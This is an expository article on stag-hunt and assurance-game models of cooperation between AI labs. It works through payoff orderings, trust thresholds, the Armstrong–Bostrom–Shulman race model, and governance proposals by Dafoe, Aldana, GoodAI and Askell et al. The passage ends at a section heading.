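# Stag-hunt and assurance-game framings of cooperation between AI labs

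## The stag hunt and the games it is confused with

The stag hunt is a model in game theory in which the players all do best if they all cooperate, but each wants to cooperate only if the others will. Economists also call it the assurance game, because each player needs some assurance about the others before cooperating. Before 2023, several researchers and company leaders used it to describe AI labs. On their account, each lab would take more precautions, or slow down, if it were confident that its rivals would do the same. The usual alternative is to liken the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where such confidence doesn't help because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

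### Rousseau's hunters

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story in a few lines of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Some men are hunting a deer, and each knows he must stay "faithful to his post". If a hare passes within reach of one of them, Rousseau has no doubt that the man will chase it, causing the others to lose their deer.

In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) listed details that Rousseau's passage leaves open, such as how much a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. He then assumed that a hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do, that nobody can bring down a deer alone, and that a share of a deer is worth much more than a hare. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume. Two men in a rowing boat get nowhere unless both row, and a man who rows alone wastes his effort. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share,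 because each can see that the project will fail if he drops out, but Hume thought a thousand neighbours could never manage it.

The name "assurance" comes from economics. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society ought to save for the future, Amartya Sen (1967) distinguished two situations, which Hammond (2008) restates as games with many players in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In Sen's "isolation paradox", each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, although everyone would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. His "assurance problem" differs only in that cooperating is a person's best choice when all the others cooperate.

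Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) applies the stag hunt to international politics, with mutual disarmament in place of the stag. Each state most prefers that everyone disarm, then that it alone keep its arms, then an arms race, and least of all that it alone disarm. If every state ranks the outcomes this way, all of them want mutual disarmament most, and it is not obvious why any should fear that another would refuse to disarm. Jervis answers that the other state might misunderstand the situation, lack self-control, or suspect a third state. Suspicion also reinforces itself, because a state that openly doubts its neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to doubt it.

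### Four payoffs, five games

In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, both players face the same four possible payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the standard letters for them. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The order of these four payoffs is enough to identify the game.

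A stag hunt is a game in which R > T ≥ P > S. In Skyrms's version T equals P, because a hare hunter's payoff does not depend on what anyone else does. Jervis put T above P. Other orderings give other games. The table lists each game's equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. It leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Ordering | Best answer to a cooperator | Best answer to a defector | Equilibria |
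|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous of these games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with its payoffs a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. Each of two prisoners can stay silent or confess. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

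Jervis's stag hunt ranks the payoffs in the same order as the prisoner's dilemma, except that R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, is higher than T, the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, better information about the other player doesn't change the incentive to defect, so somebody has to alter the payoffs, for instance with a contract that carries penalties. In a stag hunt, good information about the other player may be enough to bring about cooperation.

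Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Joint defection is the worst outcome for both players, even worse than being the only one to yield, so the best reply to a reckless opponent is to yield, and each player has a motive to look reckless. A lab would be in this position if it thought that two careless labs were far more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. In deadlock, the players prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so neither wants an agreement to cooperate. In harmony, cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. For example, a lab that would protect its models from theft out of self-interest needs no promise from its rivals before it improves its security.

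When two parties both defect, their conduct alone does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, or a stag hunt in which cooperation failed. Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three outcomes, in which Britain builds, Russia builds, or both build. It recommended building, because Russia building alone would be by far the worst of the three for Britain. It left out the outcome in which neither country builds, which is R. Without knowing whether Britain preferred R to T, in which Britain alone builds, nobody can tell whether the two empires faced a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

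*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts people have used them to explain, and calls for better models of how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority. The same criticism applies to models of cooperation between labs. A two-by-two table leaves out inspection and contracts, so it can show why a lab might want an agreement but not how labs would keep to it.

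### The trust threshold

How sure does a player in a stag hunt have to be? Let *p* be the probability, in the player's own estimate, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating then pays *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and defecting pays *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Cooperating is the better choice when

*p*(R − T) > (1 − *p*)(P − S).

The difference R − T is what a player gains by cooperating with someone who cooperates. P − S is what it loses by cooperating with someone who defects. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other's cooperation at which cooperating is a best choice:

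*p*\* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In a stag hunt, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Suppose that R, S, T and P are 10, 1, 8 and 5. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and loses 4 if the other defects, so it is the better choice only if the probability that the other cooperates is above 4/6, or two thirds. At exactly two thirds, both choices are worth 7 on average. A player who puts the probability at 60% expects 6.4 from cooperating and 6.8 from defecting, and should defect, even though both players know that they both prefer the outcome that gives them 10 each. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so defecting is better at any probability.

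Jervis wrote that cooperation becomes more likely when the rewards of mutual cooperation rise, when being exploited does less harm, when exploiting the other side yields less, or when mutual defection does more harm. In the formula, each of these changes lowers the threshold. In the example, shifting any one payoff by two points (R up to 12, S up to 3, T down to 6 or P down to 3) lowers it from two thirds to one half. His remaining condition is anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, which raises *p* without changing the threshold.

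Jervis emphasised how much a player would lose by being exploited. A hunter who will starve tonight unless he eats is likely to take the hare, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of menace. He cited the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead made catastrophe nearly certain. In the game's terms, they disagreed about the size of S, the payoff to a player who cooperates when the other defects.

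### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

Since a stag hunt has two equilibria, knowing that the players are rational does not reveal which one they will reach. Joint cooperation is payoff-dominant because both players get more from it than from joint defection. In a symmetric two-player stag hunt, a choice is risk-dominant if it is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Defecting is therefore risk-dominant when the trust threshold is above one half, and cooperating is when it is below. With payoffs of 10, 1, 8 and 5, a player who gives even odds expects 5.5 from cooperating and 6.5 from defecting, so defecting is risk-dominant. Skyrms's hunters get 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting deer alone. Their threshold is three quarters, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. Payoff dominance and risk dominance often conflict, but not always.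 If the payoff for cooperating alone (S) rises from 1 to 4 in the first example, the threshold drops to one third and cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to select when the criteria conflict. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, remark that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification was questionable. One defence of the ranking draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality from the start. In their example, you are offered a bet that wins you $10,000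 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The payoff-dominant choice is to accept, but the trust threshold is nine tenths, and they suspected that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger. Players in laboratory experiments also often fail to reach the better equilibrium. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, later proposed a different method, which estimates the probability of each equilibrium from the strength of each player's incentives and picks the most probable.

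Models that assume less about how players ought to reason also support risk dominance. In earlier work on two-player games, Carlsson and van Damme had shown that slight uncertainty about the payoffs can justify selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. Skyrms studied populations that learn by trial and imitation. Where nearly everyone hunts hare, the few who try for deer do badly and give up. If players occasionally change strategy at random, the population will sometimes jump from one equilibrium to the other, but if such changes are rare, it spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant one, which is hare with his payoffs.

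Skyrms did find two conditions that favor deer hunting. If one central figure deals with everyone and seldom changes strategy, the population spends about half its time hunting deer. If hunters can choose their partners, and change partners faster than they change strategies, deer hunters find one another, prosper and attract imitators. The second result may offer AI labs little comfort, because a hare hunter in Skyrms's model does not affect hunts he takes no part in, whereas two careful labs that team up are still racing a careless third.

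Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson show that the main theories of equilibrium selection agree when there are two players but generally disagree when there are more. Under Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance, if a stag is worth 1 and the hunt needs everybody, two hunters will favour hares once a hare is worth more than 0.5. For three hunters the threshold is about 0.38, and it falls towards zero as the group grows. This roughly matches Hume's expectation that a thousand neighbours would fail to cooperate.

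### How repetition changes a prisoner's dilemma

A repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same players can turn into a stag hunt. Hobbes gave an early version of this argument. His character the Foole holds that breaking a covenant can be reasonable, and Hobbes replies that nobody who knows a person has broken one will take him into a society again. Skyrms worked out an exact version. The payoffs in each round are 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for cooperating alone, 4 for defecting alone and 2 for joint defection. After each round there is a 0.6 probability of another, so the players can expect two and a half rounds. They choose between always defecting and Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on.

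Two Trigger players each get 3 a round, for a total of 7.5, and two constant defectors each get 2 a round, for a total of 5. When a Trigger player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 7, while the Trigger player gets 1 and then 2 in each later round, for a total of 4. The repeated game therefore has R = 7.5, S = 4, T = 7 and P = 5, which makes it a stag hunt with a trust threshold of two thirds.

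More generally, if the probability of another round is *d*, the threshold for these payoffs is (1 − *d*)/*d*. Below *d* = 0.5 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above two thirds cooperation becomes risk-dominant, and at 0.9 cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the other player is a Trigger player is above one in nine. Jervis had reached a similar view without the arithmetic. In his view, each side in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma would gladly give up the power to defect if the other did too, but would otherwise keep it.

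The argument holds only if each player can see a defection in time to respond and expects the game to last long enough for the response to hurt. If one side could win for good in a single round, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. Skyrms acknowledged that even when these conditions hold, repetition only replaces a problem of incentives with a problem of trust, because a player who expects to meet constant defectors will still defect.

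### What cooperating means for a lab

In the application to AI, a lab cooperates if it keeps up a certain level of safety work when dropping some of it would get a product out sooner. For example, it might test a model thoroughly before release, or delay the release until it understands a fault. In a more demanding sense, a lab cooperates if it trains or releases its next system later than it could. A lab defects if it cuts the safety work or presses ahead. Labs can cooperate in either sense and still compete. Airlines compete for passengers while all of them maintain their engines, and two labs that each spend three months on testing can still compete for customers and staff. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had this kind of cooperation in mind when they wrote about responsible AI development in 2019.

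If both labs are careful, they share a market and run a low risk of disaster, so each gets a payoff of 10. If only one cuts corners, it gets ahead, but it has less reason to trust its system and a greater chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it gets 8. Its careful rival falls behind and is still exposed to those accidents, so it gets 1. If both cut corners, neither gains a lead and accidents are even more likely, so each gets 5.

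These numbers are invented. The race is a stag hunt because they assume that a lab would rather be careful alongside a careful rival (10) than beat it by being careless (8). A lab with a strong enough wish to win might have the opposite preference, which would make the same race a prisoner's dilemma. The theory can't determine which game applies without evidence about what labs want and what they believe about the risks. The answer may also differ from one precaution to the next. A cheap test that catches embarrassing faults is probably a harmony game, while a six-month delay could lose a lab its lead, lowering S and raising T.

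Hunters can also tell more easily than labs whether the others are cooperating. A hunter is either at his post or not, and his companions will soon find out. Safety work comes in degrees and mostly happens out of other labs' sight, so two labs could each believe that they were cooperating and that the other was not.

A game with two players, DeepMind and OpenAI, is a tolerable model of the late 2010s, but by 2022 it leaves out at least Anthropic and the research arms of the large technology companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google had started its own research team, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, and in 2019 it added a profit-seeking arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. A group that had left OpenAI founded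 Anthropic in 2021. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind in April 2023.

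## How the framing entered AI governance research, 2013 to 2020

Researchers modelled AI development as a race before they began to treat safety as a question of mutual confidence. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the model, teams competing to build the first powerful AI cut their precautions until none of them gains by cutting further. This isn't a stag hunt, but many later authors started from this model when they asked how developers or governments could cooperate.

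### A race between teams

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk, so a team's precautions don't reduce it if the team loses.

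A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *μ* is small.

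Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, since a winner expects *s* and a loser expects (1 − *e*)*s*. But the cut also makes the AI riskier in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway, and this costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

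*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety, and as *μ* approaches zero the teams take no precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *Δ*/*e* − *Δ*. Winning at that level would give it the same expected payoff as losing, so it has no reason to try.

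Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. These are the risks when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

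Armstrong and colleagues expected enmity and extra teams to raise the risk, but they called the effect of information surprising. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. The order of the other two cases varies. With low enmity and a small *μ*, the risk is lower when teams know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

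The finding about information concerns only what teams know about capability, so it is weaker evidence than it appears against the hope that labs can reassure one another by being open. The model has no case in which teams observe each other's precautions before choosing their own. Showing rivals a lab's testing procedures would give them different information from showing them how close it was to a breakthrough, though an inspector might struggle to see one without the other. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy about capability can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

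### Why the teams are not hunting a stag

In one case, two teams know nothing about capabilities, and *e* and *μ* both equal 1. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time with an AI that is certain to work, for an expected payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium, however, both choose a safety level of one half and expect only 0.25. Both would prefer total safety, but neither would stick to it, because a team facing a totally safe rival does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82. This raises its expected payoff to 0.54 and cuts the rival's to 0.33. The rival then does best by dropping to about 0.70, and so on until both reach one half.

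Trust doesn't stop the teams from cutting safety, because the first team to do so is already fully confident that the other is safe. In a stag hunt, a team with that confidence would have no reason to cut safety. A stag hunt also has a second equilibrium, in which everyone cooperates, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find a single symmetric equilibrium in each of their three cases. They suggest that agreements could move the teams away from this equilibrium. Such an agreement needs enforcement, since each team would want to break it.

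If *μ* is at least *en*, however, the teams take full precautions without any agreement. The slide also depends on teams being able to cut safety by small amounts. Suppose the two teams in the example could choose only between total safety and a level of one half. Each would still get 0.5 if both were safe and 0.25 if both were careless, but a team that was careless alone would get about 0.44, and its careful rival 0.125. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of two thirds. So a safety standard that a lab either meets or plainly fails might do more than a general promise to be careful, provided that labs couldn't fall slightly short of it unnoticed.

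Changing the payoffs can also make the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, keep the model but treat the teams as firms that each promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then hurts less because the winner keeps less, so the promise works like a reduction in enmity. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes whose success they rate as a fifth as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.56. In the two-team example, this raises the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. The promise takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a firm risks nothing by signing first.

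### Calls to collaborate

Nick Bostrom, who developed the model with two colleagues, brought it to a much larger readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the worst case he described, all the teams are equally capable, so the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium nobody spends anything on safety. Bostrom thought real competitors might reach that point step by step, as a team that feared falling behind took a little more risk and its rivals did the same.

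Bostrom proposed that the competitors collaborate. They would then be in less of a hurry, could spend more on safety, could share ideas about how to control an AI, and would have less reason to fight over it. He also proposed a moral norm that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could adopt a version of it cheaply by promising to share any profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. Bostrom wrote about states as well as companies. He expected trouble in bargaining over a deal and enforcing it, as one would if the race matched the model. He did not suggest that the competitors already wanted to be careful and lacked only confidence in one another.

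In January 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, drew up 23 principles for AI. The fifth, on "race avoidance", set out a public norm for developers: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) applied this principle to companies, which stand to gain money, prestige and market power by being first. A separate principle covers an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2017).

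The principle is unconditional, so a team that accepted it would still have to decide what to do if a rival cut corners, and how it would find out. Those two questions are most of the problem in a stag hunt. Still, a norm that many developers endorse can make each of them a little more confident that the others will be careful. In the list as the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reproduces it, the preceding principle is that researchers and developers should have a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency".

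Talk can reduce people's confidence as well as build it. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of describing AI development as a race, separately from the risks of an actual race. They cited industrial research groups bidding for the same few talented researchers, and states such as China announcing plans to lead the world in AI. They warned that either the talk or an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

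Talk of a race could do a great deal of harm in a stag hunt, but perhaps not much in a prisoner's dilemma, where the players were going to defect anyway. In a stag hunt, a lab that keeps hearing that its rivals will stop at nothing lowers its estimate of the chance that they will cooperate. That estimate may fall below the lab's trust threshold even though nobody's preferences have changed. Jervis described the same self-reinforcing suspicion between states. Race talk might also change the payoffs, by persuading people that the winner will take everything. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint about governments, calling the story of an AI arms race a mistaken view of the risks that creates new ones.

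### Dafoe's conditions for cooperation

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Future of Humanity Institute's work on governance, set out a programme for the field in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). He treated a race to build advanced AI as a danger to the whole world, and listed the available remedies in order of formality, from unwritten norms through agreements and treaties to permanent institutions. He then gave six conditions that he thought would make international cooperation more likely:

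1. the parties see a strong interest in reaching an agreement;
2. they already trust one another to some extent;
3. they agree on what compliance would consist of;
4. everyone can verify compliance easily and quickly;
5. a party that the others betray doesn't lose much;
6. the incentives to defect are otherwise low.

Four of these match conditions that Jervis had already given. A strong interest in agreement, a small loss from betrayal and weak incentives to defect all lower the trust threshold, while existing trust raises the probability of the other side cooperating, which a player compares with that threshold. The other two, agreement on what compliance means and quick verification, do not appear in a two-by-two table, where all players are assumed to know what counts as cooperating. Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other areas of international cooperation on the last four conditions.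 He thought it might do better on interest in agreement, if governments came to see an unrestrained race as a threat to human survival, and on existing trust, because he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

Dafoe was writing here about states. So was Zwetsloot (2018), who thanks Dafoe for his suggestions and includes the heading "Deterrence and Assurance" in a reading list on AI and international security. "Assurance" has a narrower meaning in international relations than in Sen's economics. Assuring an adversary means convincing it that you won't harm it if it complies, since a threat has little force against someone who expects to suffer either way. Both meanings involve making a promise believable, but only Sen's implies a particular order of payoffs.

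### Aldana's four games

*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a 2018 essay that Ehrik Aldana wrote at Yale with Dafoe as his adviser, models coordination as a game between the United States and China. Aldana chose countries as the players because he expected governments to end up controlling the most advanced AI, either by developing it themselves or by supervising the companies that did. Each country can join a "coordination regime" that sets and enforces safety measures, or defect and pursue AI outside it. Depending on the payoffs, the two might face a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock or a stag hunt. Aldana considered the stag hunt the most desirable of the four and gave the Paris climate agreement as an approximate example.

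He ranked the outcomes of the stag hunt correctly. On his scale from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), a country that faces a defector gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. But this ranking contradicts his claim that cooperating is each side's "dominant strategy", meaning the better choice whatever the other side does.

The slip recurs in his worked example. Aldana gave each country a payoff equal to the benefits it expects from AI minus the harms, and filled in numbers that were supposed to produce a stag hunt. They give these results, with country A's payoff first:

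| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.19, 2.71 | −4.91, 2.51 |
| A defects | −4.81, −7.49 | −10.1, −10.4 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. A therefore does better by cooperating in both cases. So does B, which gets 2.71 by cooperating and 2.51 by defecting if A cooperates, and −7.49 and −10.4 if A defects. This is a harmony game, and its only equilibrium is joint cooperation.

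The numbers follow from Aldana's assumption that a country should expect to lose from its own project. A has an even chance of gaining 7 or losing 17, so its expected loss from pursuing the project alone is 5. It would do better to stay out of the race even if everyone else joined.

Changing the numbers would not easily have fixed the example. In Aldana's formulas, a country that defects gains the value of its own project. It also keeps its share of the joint project if the other country cooperates, but gives up that share if the other country defects. In a stag hunt, defecting must be worse than cooperating when the other country cooperates, and better when the other country defects. The country's own project must therefore have a negative value, and the joint project must be worth even less. So the formulas yield a stag hunt only if both countries expect to lose on balance even when they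 cooperate.

This odd result follows from the assumption that a country that keeps the agreement still gets its full share of the joint project after its partner cheats. If B lost that share, worth 4.41, it would get −11.9 by cooperating with a defector and −10.4 by defecting. B would then have to consider what A was likely to do, as a hunter does in a stag hunt.

The two games have different policy implications. Aldana concluded that stag hunts are likely when governments think the potential harm from AI is much greater than the benefit, and he recommended persuading the public and political leaders of the catastrophic risks. In the game he simulated, that would be enough, because a government convinced that its own project was more likely to hurt than help would drop it without first needing assurance from Beijing or Washington. In a real stag hunt, two governments could both be convinced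 of the danger and still race because each doubted the other. Aldana also suggested that a leader might make a dramatic public declaration of willingness to negotiate. Such reassurance could be needed in a real stag hunt, but it would be unnecessary in his simulated game.

In a 2019 paper, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield moved the question from states to companies and asked which conditions would make each lab more willing to cooperate. As with states, it is easy to mistake a precaution that a lab would have taken anyway for evidence that assurance works.

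### Contests and workshops

Aldana's essay was also an entry in a public competition for ideas on how to deal with an AI race. GoodAI, a Prague company that aims to build human-level AI, ran the competition from January to May 2018. Its *Round results* list his essay among the top solutions, each of which won $3,000.

The contest grew out of two workshops. Participants at the first, in Prague in May 2017, concentrated on developers and companies. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, including ÓhÉigeartaigh (2017), started from the worry, based on the Armstrong model, that developers competing to come first would neglect safety work. They recommended that competitors build trust step by step, beginning with low-stakes cooperation such as training talent together or bringing safety researchers into industry. They also proposed a kind of helpline where any developer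 could get safety advice anonymously, without revealing what they were working on.

Starting small makes sense in a stag hunt, since a player can learn about the others without losing much if they defect. But the evidence is weak, because a lab that would abandon its precautions when a decisive lead was within reach still has good reason to join a training scheme beforehand. Small joint projects can show that a partner is competent and meets routine commitments, but not how it will behave when it could gain a lot by defecting.

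The list of possible racers grew to include government and military bodies at the second workshop, in Tokyo in October 2017. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported that participants considered trust a precondition for cooperation and thought that actors who were open about their goals and consistent in their conduct would form more lasting alliances. Some doubted that anyone should try to avoid a race, because competition can also be useful, and preferred to speak of managing it. They thought ordinary progress in specialised AI was unlikely to set off a winner-takes-all contest. One of their aims was a world in which "it needs to be okay to come second". In stag-hunt terms, that would raise S, the payoff for cooperating alone, and so lower the trust threshold. They had no answer for how to deal with unknown developers who refused to cooperate.

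The contest didn't supply one either. According to Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, 194 people from 41 countries registered and submitted 59 entries. The judges scored entries partly on whether competitors in the AI race would accept the idea, for instance by publicly pledging to follow it. They awarded six entries a total of $15,000 but found no complete and robust solution among them. In September 2018 GoodAI published *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), which lays out three hypothetical paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities.

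The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, brought many of the same people together with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2018) reported on the institute's 2018 meeting and covered governments and companies in separate chapters. They recommended that companies signal their willingness to cooperate through public statements, joint research and leading by example. Seth Baum's 2017 survey gave them some grounds for optimism, since he had found 45 projects aiming at AGI, many of them linked by collaboration or shared staff.

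Their comparison with earlier races was less encouraging. Satellites can spot a rocket site or a nuclear plant, but a dangerous AI project may look just like a harmless one, and they doubted that anybody could reliably monitor all the developers. The International Space Station attracted partners partly because a joint project could outspend any outsider, but small groups would have less reason to join a joint AGI project if they could build AGI cheaply themselves. A developer close to success might tell the others that its system was safe and would benefit everyone, but it would have trouble proving this, and the others would have a strong incentive to stop it. In 2018, people in the field already recognised that developers might sincerely want to reassure one another and have no way to do it.

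Duettmann, Karp and colleagues wrote a second Foresight report with the same main title, *Artificial General Intelligence*, after a meeting in San Francisco in June 2019. They called for "common knowledge and coordination mechanisms" to reduce racing and the pressure to trade safety for performance. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The report never mentions the stag hunt, but the phrase comes close to describing what the hunters need, since a hunter who would stay at his post may still leave if he thinks the others doubt that he will stay.

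The phrase came from a session on China that Brian Tse, a researcher at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, led at the meeting. Tse proposed working through developers instead of governments, using partnerships between individual labs, consortia of companies and universities, and networks of experts. He reasoned that technical exchanges about risk could continue while relations between the two governments got worse, because researchers in both countries share many practices and values. But he saw an obstacle in American officials' restrictions on investment and scrutiny of academic exchanges, which were already under way for fear that Chinese partners would use the results for other purposes. Labs might therefore need government permission to work together, even if they trusted each other.

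## Five conditions for cooperation between AI companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, was the fullest account before 2023 of safety among AI companies as an assurance problem. It examines what would make companies more willing to develop AI responsibly while they compete. Development counts as responsible if most people would tolerate the system's risks and accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A responsible company tests its systems, studies their likely effects on society, and is willing to delay or abandon one that fails. The paper defines cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of this work.

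OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter version for general readers, presents the same view. It illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company that has barely tested its image-recognition model outside the laboratory. The company fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it releases the model anyway and hopes that its in-house tests were enough.

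### Why safety pays too little

In most industries, companies have three outside reasons to make safe products. Customers prefer them, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues thought all three were probably weaker for AI.

Customers can reward safety only if they can assess it, and few can judge a complex model any better than an airline passenger can judge the aircraft's software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to learn about failures that might be irreversible. The company may not know how safe its system is either, because engineers can't fully explain what a neural network does or test every input. If the company is overconfident, it will spend too little on safety.

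Many of the harms also fall on people who never bought the product. If software for assessing defendants before trial is biased, the defendants suffer more than the authorities that bought it. A court would struggle to hold any one company responsible for a general loss of trust in online information. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage the worst accidents. Few regulations dealt specifically with AI in 2019. Good ones would require technical knowledge that regulators often lacked, and a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

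Askell and colleagues used Microsoft as an example of a company that might prefer to build a safer product but couldn't count on recovering the cost. Microsoft had already asked for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition.

A later model, from Tsoy's (2026) *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, supports part of their argument. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety work benefits all of them, but the provider can't recover the full value through its fees, so it may invest less than would maximize the industry's profits. The competing firms generally invest more in their own safety work than would maximize those profits. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Because it has only one provider, it shows how a market can under-reward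 safety without a race between labs.

### The first-mover assumption

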